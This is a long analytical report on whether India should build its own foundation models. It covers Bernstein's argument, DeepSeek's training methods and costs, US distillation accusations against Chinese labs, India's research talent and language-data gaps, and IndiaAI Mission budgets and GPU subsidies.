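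Nilekani co-founded Infosys, one of the companies that prospered by building on other people's platforms, but he held this position before the current dispute. The Center for the Advanced Study of India, at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes his 2023 advice to look at the problems that existing technology had failed to solve and "not to look too hard at the technology". In Business Today's *AI's power imbalance* (2025), he accepted that AI would concentrate wealth and power but still thought India should build for scale instead of chasing supremacy.

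A farming application shows what Indian companies could own. *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank, describes an application that identifies a crop pest from a photograph and suggests a remedy. A specialised model trained on local crops, soils and diseases identifies the pest. A small language model only translates, so that farmers can ask questions aloud in their own language. The scarce part is the local data, which in many cases does not exist yet. Researchers would have to collect it with farmers, and a foreign developer could not make up for its absence by building a larger LLM.

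Takshashila also explains why nobody in California is likely to build this application. Farmers, patients and schoolchildren in India have large needs and little ability to pay. That protects an Indian developer from foreign competition but also means the developer won't earn much. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau and Bernstein use the word "value" differently. In a paper, the bureau calls the application layer the place where AI delivers real value, by which it means better courts, weather forecasts and public services. Bernstein means profit. India could gain a great deal from AI through these public benefits while its companies earned little.

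The Indian government's economists also advise against making foundation models the centrepiece of its strategy. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter in the finance ministry's Economic Survey for 2025–26, describes a choice of whether to spend scarce resources on frontier-scale models or on domain-specific systems that match Indian priorities. It argues that the countries and companies that moved first are locked into heavy energy use, growing financial commitments and uncertain revenue, and that India can avoid their mistakes by starting later.

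The Survey prefers small models built for particular tasks. They need less computing power, and some can run on a phone or a personal computer. Hospitals and defence agencies could use them without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and an export order can't switch off a model that runs on the user's own machine. The Survey's plan would therefore reduce the security risk as well as the cost. Bernstein's proposal for domain-specific models looks much the same, but Bernstein presents them as a step towards owning foundation models, while the Survey presents them as a better use of the money.

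The Survey also warns that reliance on foreign multinationals could limit India's diplomatic choices and that AI could hollow out the IT industry, although it considers complete self-sufficiency neither feasible nor efficient. It concedes in a footnote that Indian work on frontier models will produce practical knowledge that helps smaller models.

Kapoor and Saad, writing for India's Institute for Competitiveness in February 2026, doubt that being late is such an advantage, because foreign companies used the delay to establish themselves. In a survey by the Competition Commission of India, 67% of companies were building applications with foreign foundation models, while only 23% had invested in their own training data or adapted models. Most of the surveyed companies therefore lacked the one asset that would let them keep their profit when a cheaper or better model appeared.

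The Pioneer's *Silicon Valley is spending $700 billion on AI* makes the most forceful argument about waste. The columnist, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, compares the ₹10,372 crore (roughly $1.25 billion) that India committed to the IndiaAI Mission over five years with the large American technology companies' infrastructure spending in 2026 alone, which is more than 500 times as large. Japan's government spent heavily in the 1980s on its "Fifth Generation" computer project, and commercial personal computers overtook it. The columnist argues that India should let American investors pay for the models and bear the losses, and build a workforce that installs, audits and repairs AI for companies around the world.

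The comparison of budgets shows that India can't match American spending, but it may not need to, since DeepSeek came close to the best American models at far lower cost. The proposed alternative is also vulnerable to automation. The same column warns that AI agents are taking over the coding, testing and back-office tasks that India exports, and developers of those agents will also try to automate the installing and auditing. Companies may need Indian engineers to supervise AI for years, but they will pay for fewer hours as the models become more reliable.

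### Raghavan's reply

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, bases his argument on control. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he argued that AI affects so much of life that India must understand it at a fundamental level or become a "digital colony" that depends on other countries for a core technology (ANI, *India Must Build Sovereign AI or Risk Becoming a 'Digital Colony'*, 2026). In an earlier article, *India Needs a Sovereign AI Ecosystem* (2025), he described the aim as control, resilience and relevance, and denied that it meant isolation.

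Raghavan's main precedent is the India Stack, the country's set of public digital systems, which includes the instant payment network UPI. Raghavan said India once relied on proprietary foreign technology for such things, then built open systems that everyone could use. Nilekani, who helped build UPI, concludes from the same success that India is good at serving people at enormous scale. Raghavan's reading fits the history of UPI better in one respect. India built the shared layer itself and left the payment apps to private companies, whereas Nilekani's plan for AI would have India build the apps and rely on others for the shared layer.

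UPI is only a partial precedent, because a payment network can run for many years on much the same design, while an Indian model would need repeated investment to play a comparable role in AI.

Raghavan's second argument concerns language. India has 22 official languages, and Raghavan said speech changes every 50 kilometres or so. Sarvam trained small models from scratch on a large and varied set of Indian data, and Raghavan said they did better than foreign models in Indian languages. If that lead lasts, an Indian company could own both the application and the model in a market where foreign developers are weak. Raghavan has a commercial interest in the argument because Sarvam sells models to businesses and governments.

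Proof that application companies earn more than model owners would not refute Raghavan's first argument. A country might sensibly accept lower profits to keep control of the software in its courts and hospitals, as many countries do with defence equipment. But its government would need to budget for the extra cost, and couldn't rely on investors to pay it in the hope of high returns.

### Who has earned the money so far

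AI application companies are keeping a growing share of their revenue after the direct costs of providing their products. Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* (2026) reports that this share, called gross margin, rose from 33% in 2024 to 38% in 2025, based on the investment firm ICONIQ's December 2025 survey of about 300 executives. The executives expected 45% in 2026. Most of them worked for American companies with less than $100 million in revenue, so Indian margins could be quite different.

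The same survey partly supports Bernstein's view. Companies that improved both models and products reported margins of 53%, compared with 45% for those that worked only on applications, according to SaaStr's *The Execution Era of AI*. But the companies with higher margins didn't necessarily train foundation models. A company can gain an advantage by adapting someone else's open-weight model, at a small fraction of the cost of training one.

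ICONIQ's next survey, the *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), was more optimistic, projecting average margins on all AI products of 53% in 2026 and 59% in 2027. SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* (2026) gives 2027 margin projections of 60% for applications and 67% for AI infrastructure and platforms. Bernstein predicts a gap in this direction, but a 60% margin hardly suggests that applications are being forced out of business. SaaStr attributes the improvement to cheaper model use, larger sales and routing (sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it). It doesn't credit any new power to raise prices.

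Model owners have not been earning better margins than application companies. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 at about 44%, close to the 45% that application companies expected for the year. Figures from Anthropic's accounts, published by the research firm Sacra, show an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter its revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second. Anthropic blamed the decline mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing power.

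At that ratio, about ₹23 of the ₹40 that the hypothetical Indian company pays for model use would go to computing and infrastructure, including computing to train new models. An Indian developer in Anthropic's place would also have to buy most of its chips from American suppliers, so owning the model would bring only part of the ₹40 back to India.

Investors in Anthropic are betting that the balance will change. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), the company projects that its gross margin will rise from roughly 50% to 77% by 2028. Cheaper computing could make that possible without hurting customers, but if Anthropic gets there by raising prices, Bernstein's prediction will come true for everyone who can't switch.

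Many customers can switch to cheaper models, and some have. Lindy, a San Francisco startup that makes AI assistants for email and calendars, was paying Anthropic more than it paid its two dozen or so employees. In June it moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which its founder called ten times cheaper, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Another founder told NPR that a cheaper model wasn't worth having if his company then spent two or three weeks fixing its mistakes. His company makes a tool for programmers, and programming is one of the uses for which Bernstein expects frontier models to keep their premium. Switching to Chinese models also depends on China's policy. KrASIA's article mentions a Reuters report in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the country's advanced models.

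AI bills can rise even when tokens get cheaper. Gartner (2026), a business research company, forecasts that the cost of model use for each agentic workflow, a job that AI carries out in many steps, will rise more than fivefold through 2028 even as model prices fall. HFS Research's *AI meter is running, India's IT clients are rethinking their models* (2026) reports that TCS, HCL Technologies and Wipro told investors that clients were moving routine work to smaller models to contain spending. A change in a supplier's terms can raise bills just as more use can. Inside Retail's *Why are tech giants rethinking expensive AI models?* quotes an executive whose customers went 20% to 30% over budget after a new licensing scheme. That overrun is about the same size as the price rise that cost the invented company two-thirds of its profit.

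For Indian IT companies, this rethinking also creates work, because someone has to test the smaller models, decide which tasks they can handle and move the software to them. The available totals don't show how much the companies earn from such projects. India's exports of software services reached $221.4 billion in the financial year 2025–26, up 8.2%, according to central bank figures cited by Lan (2026) in *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That total covers all software services, so strong AI work could be offsetting a decline in older business, or the reverse. Lan also cites a net loss of 1,427 jobs in one quarter, which is tiny relative to the industry's six million employees.

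Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, less than a sixth of those Indian exports, but it is growing far faster. Anthropic expected its revenue to more than double between the first and second quarters of 2026. Most of its revenue comes from large corporate customers, the same kind that Indian IT companies serve.

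## Why India has not produced a DeepSeek

No Indian company has released a model that competes with the best from China or the United States. According to Outlook Business, Bernstein calls this gap structural because IT services companies did not give India the data, research and talent that consumer internet platforms produced elsewhere. Das reports that China's internet giants built up all three and now help Chinese companies make competitive models at lower cost.

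According to Jindal Global University's summary of Bernstein's argument, Indian companies find it more rewarding to fine-tune someone else's model than to risk building an original one.

This explanation does not easily account for DeepSeek itself, which ran no search engine, social network or messaging service before it trained the models that made it famous.

### A laboratory inside a hedge fund

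DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, China, that uses computer models to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the fund, set up DeepSeek in 2023 and financed it with High-Flyer's money. DeepSeek had no outside investors and did not need to earn anything from its models in its first years. The managers of an Indian IT services company, which reports profits every quarter and bills clients for its engineers' time, would have found such a project hard to justify.

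High-Flyer had also bought GPUs for its own research before DeepSeek existed. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* puts the company's holdings at 10,000 Nvidia A100s, worth close to $80 million, and 50,000 H800s, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The center values the H800s at another $50 million, or $1,000 each, which can't be right. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, at which a chip would have paid for itself in three weeks. At the price of the older A100s, the H800s would have cost $400 million.

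Liang told Chinese journalists that he cared more about ability than experience and hired mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. That policy works only in a country whose universities train such people and whose graduates stay.

### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. It pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 H800 GPUs for a little under two months. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the computing time for each stage and a cost based on a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

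| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek had stated that the total covered only the final run, though it became famous as the price of a near-frontier model. It excludes earlier research and trial runs of designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and counts the chips at a rental price, which spreads their purchase cost over years of use. The A100s alone cost about 14 times as much as the final run. The table shows almost no cost for post-training partly because DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3 from one of its R1 models, whose own training is not included.

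A company with a proven method could perhaps train a similar model on rented chips for $5.6 million, but one that had to develop the method would also have to pay for failed experiments.

### How DeepSeek saved computing

The largest saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Most layers of the model contain many small networks, called experts. For each token, a routing step scores the experts and picks the eight best matches, which run alongside a shared part that processes every token. The other experts are skipped, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Using all of them would take about 18 times as much arithmetic.

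The design wastes chips if most tokens go to a few experts while the others sit idle. Developers usually penalise uneven use during training, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's routing score. After every training step, the software lowered this number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The adjustment changes which experts receive a token but not how much their results count, so it harms the model's answers less.

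DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers have a narrow range, so one unusually large value can force the small values near it to round to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that a large value affected only its own group, and added up partial results at higher precision. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error during training stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

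Communication between chips was another problem, because the experts sit on different machines and tokens have to be sent to them. Without changes, the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. The engineers limited each token to four machines and scheduled the work so that each chip processes one batch of data while sending another. For part of this they used PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's chips that few AI developers need.

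Two other choices had smaller or different effects. V3 was trained to predict more than one upcoming token at each position, so it learned more from the same text. It also stores a compressed version of the large set of numbers that most models keep for every earlier token in a conversation, which mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

To develop its methods, DeepSeek needed engineers who understood both the model's mathematics and how the chip worked, and an owner willing to pay for their experiments. It did not need data from a consumer platform. DeepSeek then published the methods, so an Indian team starting today would not have to rediscover them, though it would still need people able to apply them.

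### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek then released R1, the model that shook American technology companies, on 20 January 2025. It built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been through pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

DeepSeek relied heavily on training its model with problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Suppose the model tries to solve an equation eight times and gets the right answer three times. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the reasoning in those three attempts more likely and the reasoning in the other five less likely. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to imitate. Over many problems, the model began to reason at greater length and to check and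 correct its own steps.

DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base. The resulting model, R1-Zero, could solve hard problems, but its output often mixed languages and was difficult to read. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes the company's description of how it fixed this. DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of long, readable reasoning, including some R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had cleaned up. It trained V3-Base on these examples before starting reinforcement learning again, and took examples of other kinds of task from V3's post-training data. Almost any company could collect a few thousand examples, but a strong base model is much harder to obtain unless the company downloads one.

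### DeepSeek in late 2026

DeepSeek released V3.1 and V3.2 in 2025, a preview of V4 in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash on 10 September. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and can process images. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), DeepSeek said the model beat two Chinese rivals, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on several tests of programming, cybersecurity and office automation, and outscored two American models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on some tests. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reported that an update on 17 October improved benchmark results and shortened answers.

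Developers tend to choose tests that make their own models look good, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was 11 months behind Fable 5 in June. DeepSeek is one of the leading developers of open-weight models, but an Indian company that matched it would still leave India some months behind the frontier.

Keeping that position now takes far more money than a hedge fund's profits. TMTPost's November 2026 article *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reports that DeepSeek has raised 105.5 billion yuan, roughly $15 billion, in a funding round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL. That is about 12 times the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Tencent owns WeChat, China's dominant messaging service, so a consumer platform is now helping to pay for DeepSeek's research.

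The US and China have also begun to restrict where such models can be used or shared. In October, the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order limiting DeepSeek's role in federal civilian purchasing. China's commerce ministry proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, though approval would be automatic for open-source technology, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

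### Did the missing platforms matter?

DeepSeek's history counts against Bernstein's claim about data. The company said it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Stanford CRFM gave this disclosure no marks because DeepSeek did not explain whether it had collected the material itself or used existing public collections. DeepSeek also says it licenses some datasets from other companies. An Indian developer could have gathered web pages or bought licences too, without first building a social network.

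Much of the data that platforms record is of little use for pre-training. Millions of orders from a shopping site show which shoes sell in Chennai, but a model can't learn from them how to write a program or explain a blood test. Messages contain more language, but they are private.

Alibaba seems to fit Bernstein's account better. It had a vast shopping business, a cloud computing division and its own researchers before it released its Qwen models. Nvidia, Perplexity and Stanford University were using Qwen in some of their work by December 2025, according to The Star's *China steals a march on US in tech title race* (2025). But Alibaba also used training data from outside the company. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write non-Chinese training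 material for smaller Qwen models. The money, computing power and researchers that came with the shopping business probably helped Qwen more than the shopping data did.

Several other Chinese developers, including the start-ups Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, had no such parent business. DW reported in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled Fable 5 on important benchmarks. These start-ups still benefited indirectly from China's platforms, because they could recruit from a labour market that Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu had helped to create. DeepSeek's preference for new graduates suggests that universities mattered at least as much.

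Bernstein's explanation holds up better on research and talent, but "structural" is too strong a word for all of it. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, was no more obvious a place to build a language model than an Indian IT company. Its owner chose to spend on long-term research, and India's large IT companies and conglomerates have the money to do the same. Structural factors still make success less likely in India because fewer qualified teams try.

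### Learning from American models

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency offered another explanation for China's progress. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.

A 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University shows how distillation works. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They could reuse the answers without paying OpenAI again. Distillation can transfer selected skills cheaply, but AsiaOne notes that it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need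 for advanced computing power.

Stan (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of the six companies' methods. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the value of data taken from American models.

The release dates of the American models weaken part of the charge that DeepSeek distilled them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies linked the distillation campaign to the training of V3 and R1. Of the American models they named, only versions of GPT-4 were available early enough to help train those two. Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all came out after R1, though they could have helped DeepSeek with its later releases.

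The agencies also said that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, and K3 came out in mid-July, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last part of K3's training.

DeepSeek has acknowledged that V3 may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers those models had generated. The company denied deliberately adding such answers in the final phase of pre-training.

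China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026). The commerce ministry also rejected the accusations, calling distillation a neutral method that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

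How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is still in dispute. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. V3's published design partly supports their view, since the savings from expert routing and 8-bit arithmetic did not depend on another model's answers.

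An Indian developer that copied this route would need continued access to American models, which Bernstein fears India will lose. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The agencies have since advised those companies to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. An Indian developer could therefore spend months training on answers that Anthropic or OpenAI had deliberately weakened.

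Distillation is also legally riskier for India than its common use suggests. It is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. In September American lawmakers were considering penalties for Chinese companies that copy unfairly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. A June article in Just Security had called for sanctions and for use of the Entity List, which restricts a foreign organisation's access to American technology. India buys its advanced AI chips from American companies, so a listing could stop an Indian developer from building its next model.

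Distilling an open-weight model with a permissive licence, such as R1, would avoid most of these problems, but the Indian model's abilities would then come from a Chinese model instead of an American one.

### India's missing researchers

India has many programmers but few people who do the kind of research behind DeepSeek's V3. In *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, Suri (2025) divides AI workers into researchers, application developers, and people who install and manage existing systems. India's AI workers are mostly in the third group. The country has the second-largest developer community on the code-sharing site GitHub, but its best researchers tend to leave after their first degree for graduate study in the United States or Europe, and then work there.

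In 2019 nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad, but by 2022 almost 20% stayed. Most were still leaving, so a laboratory that wanted to hire as DeepSeek did would have had to persuade many of them to stay or come back.

India ranked fourth in the world for AI publications between 2010 and 2019 but fifteenth for citations, a rough measure of how much other researchers use the work. Only 16% of its papers had a foreign co-author, the lowest share among the ten largest producers. Nine of the ten institutions that published the most AI research between 2010 and 2021 were Chinese, and none was Indian.

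Low spending is part of the cause. India spends about 0.6% of its GDP on all research and development, compared with 3% to 4% in countries that focus on innovation. Indian companies contribute only 36.4% of that, or roughly 0.2% of GDP, whereas industry accounts for about 70% of American research spending. China adopted a plan in 2017 to become a leader in AI research by 2030. India approved its AI mission seven years later and put most of the mission's money into computing infrastructure and start-ups.

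The government also set aside ₹990 crore over five years for three AI centres of excellence, which Suri puts at about $7 million a year for each. One centre's annual budget would have covered V3's final training run with a little left over. Buying High-Flyer's A100s would have taken a centre's entire budget for more than 11 years.

Some of the talent India needs has never emigrated. In the 2024 financial year, India had more than 1,700 global capability centres, which employed over 1.9 million people. Engineering research and development brought in $36 billion of their $64 billion revenue. An engineer at a centre in Bengaluru may do advanced work for an American company that owns the results. Suri wants some of these people to leave the centres and found AI companies, with help from university research parks. The centres are better evidence for Bernstein's argument about services than anything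 in shopping sites' data records, because they show that India has skilled people but foreign employers decide what they work on.

### Text that nobody has collected

Bernstein is partly right about data. There is plenty of English text, mathematics and code to train a general model, but Suri reports that training data is scarce for almost all Indian languages. The government's translation system, Bhashini, collects language samples from volunteers and handled over 100 million requests in September 2024, but it has not filled the gap. Sarvam AI had to use synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models.

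DeepSeek had an easier task than an Indian developer would, because there is much more text online in Chinese than in Indian languages. V3 did worse than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a test of factual knowledge in English but better than both on the Chinese version. An Indian developer could follow DeepSeek's methods closely and produce a model that writes excellent code but still writes Marathi poorly.

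Data from India's own platforms would help only a little. Companies such as Flipkart, Zomato and PhonePe hold large amounts of data on purchases, deliveries and payments, while foreign technology companies hold most of the other data that Indians produce online. Suri sees more promise in old regional newspapers and in radio and television recordings, which someone would have to digitise and transcribe. Telecoms networks also carry many conversations and messages in Indian languages, but using them would require consent and strong privacy rules.

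Smaller languages have much less training data. Shaastra describes a community worker in eastern India who was studying how people forage for mushrooms. The foragers called the mushrooms "gein" in Ho, a tribal language, and no translation model could give her the Hindi word. Distillation would not have helped, because a student model can't learn a word from a teacher model that lacks it. Someone would have to record the word from Ho speakers.

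## What computing power and money India has

India's government budgets far more for chips than for collecting text and speech. Its main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, sets aside 44% of its money for computing power and 1.9% for datasets. Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, quotes Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, on what this means for models in Indian languages: "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus". (The H100 is an Nvidia GPU that many developers use for training.)

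### Bernstein's 20%

The IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore, according to the IT ministry's answer to the lower house of parliament (Lok Sabha, *इंडिया एआई मिशन का कार्यान्वयन*, 2026).

| Purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
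| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads | 102.69 | 1.0% |

According to Jindal Global University, Bernstein's June 2026 report complained that less than 20% of the budget goes to foundation models. That matches the official plan, which allocates 19.0%. *IndiaAI Mission runs into challenges* (Aryan, 2025) quotes a vaguer complaint from Bernstein's September 2025 note, that the fund, spread over a handful of start-ups, "barely registers globally".

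The 19% understates the support for model developers, because they also draw on the computing budget. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that over 85% of the computing subsidy had gone to Indian generative models. If the rest of the computing money were split the same way, more than half of the Mission's budget would support foundation models. The Mission mostly pays Indian cloud companies, which import the chips, so Bernstein's other objection, that more of the money goes on imported hardware, is true only indirectly.

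A more serious problem is that the government releases the money slowly. It spent ₹19 crore on the Mission in the 2024–25 financial year. It budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, cut that to ₹800 crore during the year, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if it spends the ₹800 crore and the ₹1,000 crore in full, more than 80% of the Mission's total budget will remain for the last two years.

The Mission's agency had received ₹401 crore, or 3.9% of the total, by 9 February 2026, according to the website veda.ng, which cites another parliamentary answer. Takshashila wrote that month that the Mission had "disbursed" over ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies. The agency can't have paid out money it had not received, so most of that sum was probably promised for computing that teams had not yet used.

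### How a team gets its chips

The cabinet originally planned for at least 10,000 GPUs, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem*. The government buys few of the GPUs itself. Private cloud companies commit GPUs to the scheme and bid against one another on price, and the Mission pays part of each user's bill. By March 2026 the companies had committed 38,231 GPUs, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

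Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, students, universities and government bodies can apply through an online portal. The official list of eligible users does not include large companies such as Infosys. Officials check whether the applicant is eligible, how many computing hours it wants and how much subsidy it needs, and review large requests more closely. A successful team gets a set number of chips of one type from one provider for a fixed period, and must start by a deadline. Government bodies ran 78 of the 190 projects approved as of March 2026, more than any other group.

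Most users get a 40% subsidy. An unnamed source told Outlook Business that developers of foundation models get 100%, while a government paper, PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), mentions support for up to 25% of their computing costs through grants and equity. (PIB is the Press Information Bureau.)

Sources disagree on the size of the subsidy for the largest early award, which gave Sarvam AI 4,096 H100s for six months. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam's Open Source Leap in AI* reports a bill of ₹246.71 crore and a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, or 40%. The Press Information Bureau puts the state's support at ₹246.72 crore, which would cover the whole bill.

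The state probably pays the other 60% in return for shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake in AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must later convert into shares. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, ₹98.68 crore would buy about 0.7% of the company, and the whole bill would buy about 1.7%. Only the larger sum matches the expected 1–2% stake, unless the debentures convert at a discount.

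Developers also keep the intellectual property in their models, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The state therefore pays for much of the computing but gets only a small shareholding, too small to decide what Sarvam builds or whom it serves. But Sarvam promised to release its models under open-source licences, so other Indian companies would benefit too.

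The advertised price of about ₹65 per GPU-hour is an average over many kinds of chip. Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* reports a minister's statement in July 2025 that an H100 cost ₹92 an hour. This matches the lowest on-demand bid for the most powerful version of the H100, which PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists as ₹153, or ₹91.80 after a 40% subsidy. Much weaker chips, such as Nvidia's L4, pull the average down. The lowest bid for the L4 was ₹45.

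The bids were low even without a subsidy. E2E Networks, an Indian cloud provider, ordinarily charges ₹249 an hour for an H100, according to The Core's *India's Data Centre Boom Leaves Startups And MSMEs Behind* (2026).

### The cost of repeating DeepSeek's run

Engineers estimate the arithmetic needed to train a model with a rule of thumb:

computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to make a prediction. Calculating how to then adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per active parameter for every token. This estimate leaves out some smaller calculations, such as comparing each token with earlier ones.

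DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for this stage, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each H800 chip did about 340 trillion operations a second. The H800's rated maximum is roughly 1,000 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic and 2,000 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the rule's estimate is reasonably consistent with the reported hours. Counting all 671 billion parameters would imply that each chip ran at three times its 8-bit maximum.

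DeepSeek's training run, including the later stages, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. The H100s in the Indian scheme calculate as fast as H800s and exchange data faster, so an Indian team with the same skill should need about as many GPU-hours. The cost depends on the price used per GPU-hour.

| Price used | ₹ per GPU-hour | Cost of the run | Share of the Mission's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
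| Advertised average | 65 | ₹18 crore | 0.17% |
| H100 after the subsidy | 92 | ₹26 crore | 0.25% |
| H100 at the lowest bid | 153 | ₹43 crore | 0.41% |
| H100 at E2E's ordinary price | 249 | ₹69 crore | 0.67% |

The ₹18 crore figure is too low, because a team that rented weaker chips at ₹65 would need many more hours. The team would pay ₹26 crore, but ₹43 crore is a fairer figure for India as a whole, since taxpayers pay the subsidy. Even at the highest price, the run would take less than 1% of the Mission's budget. Sarvam's 4,096 chips could finish it in four weeks.

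A developer has to pay for more than the final training run. If a team spends ten GPU-hours on experiments for every GPU-hour of the final run, the compute bill at ₹153 an hour comes to about ₹470 crore, nearly half of what the government budgeted for the entire Mission in 2026–27. Salaries for 150 researchers at ₹1 crore each would add ₹150 crore a year, over three times the cost of the final run. If the team succeeded, its model would match one from December 2024, and teaching it to reason, as DeepSeek did with R1, would cost extra.

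### Do the official hours add up?

By August 2026 the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects. That is enough for about 3.3 training runs the size of V3's, but it would keep all 38,231 GPUs busy for only ten days.

The total of 9.318 million GPU-hours is hard to reconcile with other official figures. Sarvam's 4,096 chips alone would supply about 18 million GPU-hours over six months. The portal's own page, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, lists a total subsidy of about ₹1,326 crore. That works out to over ₹1,400 per GPU-hour, about nine times the lowest bid for an H100.

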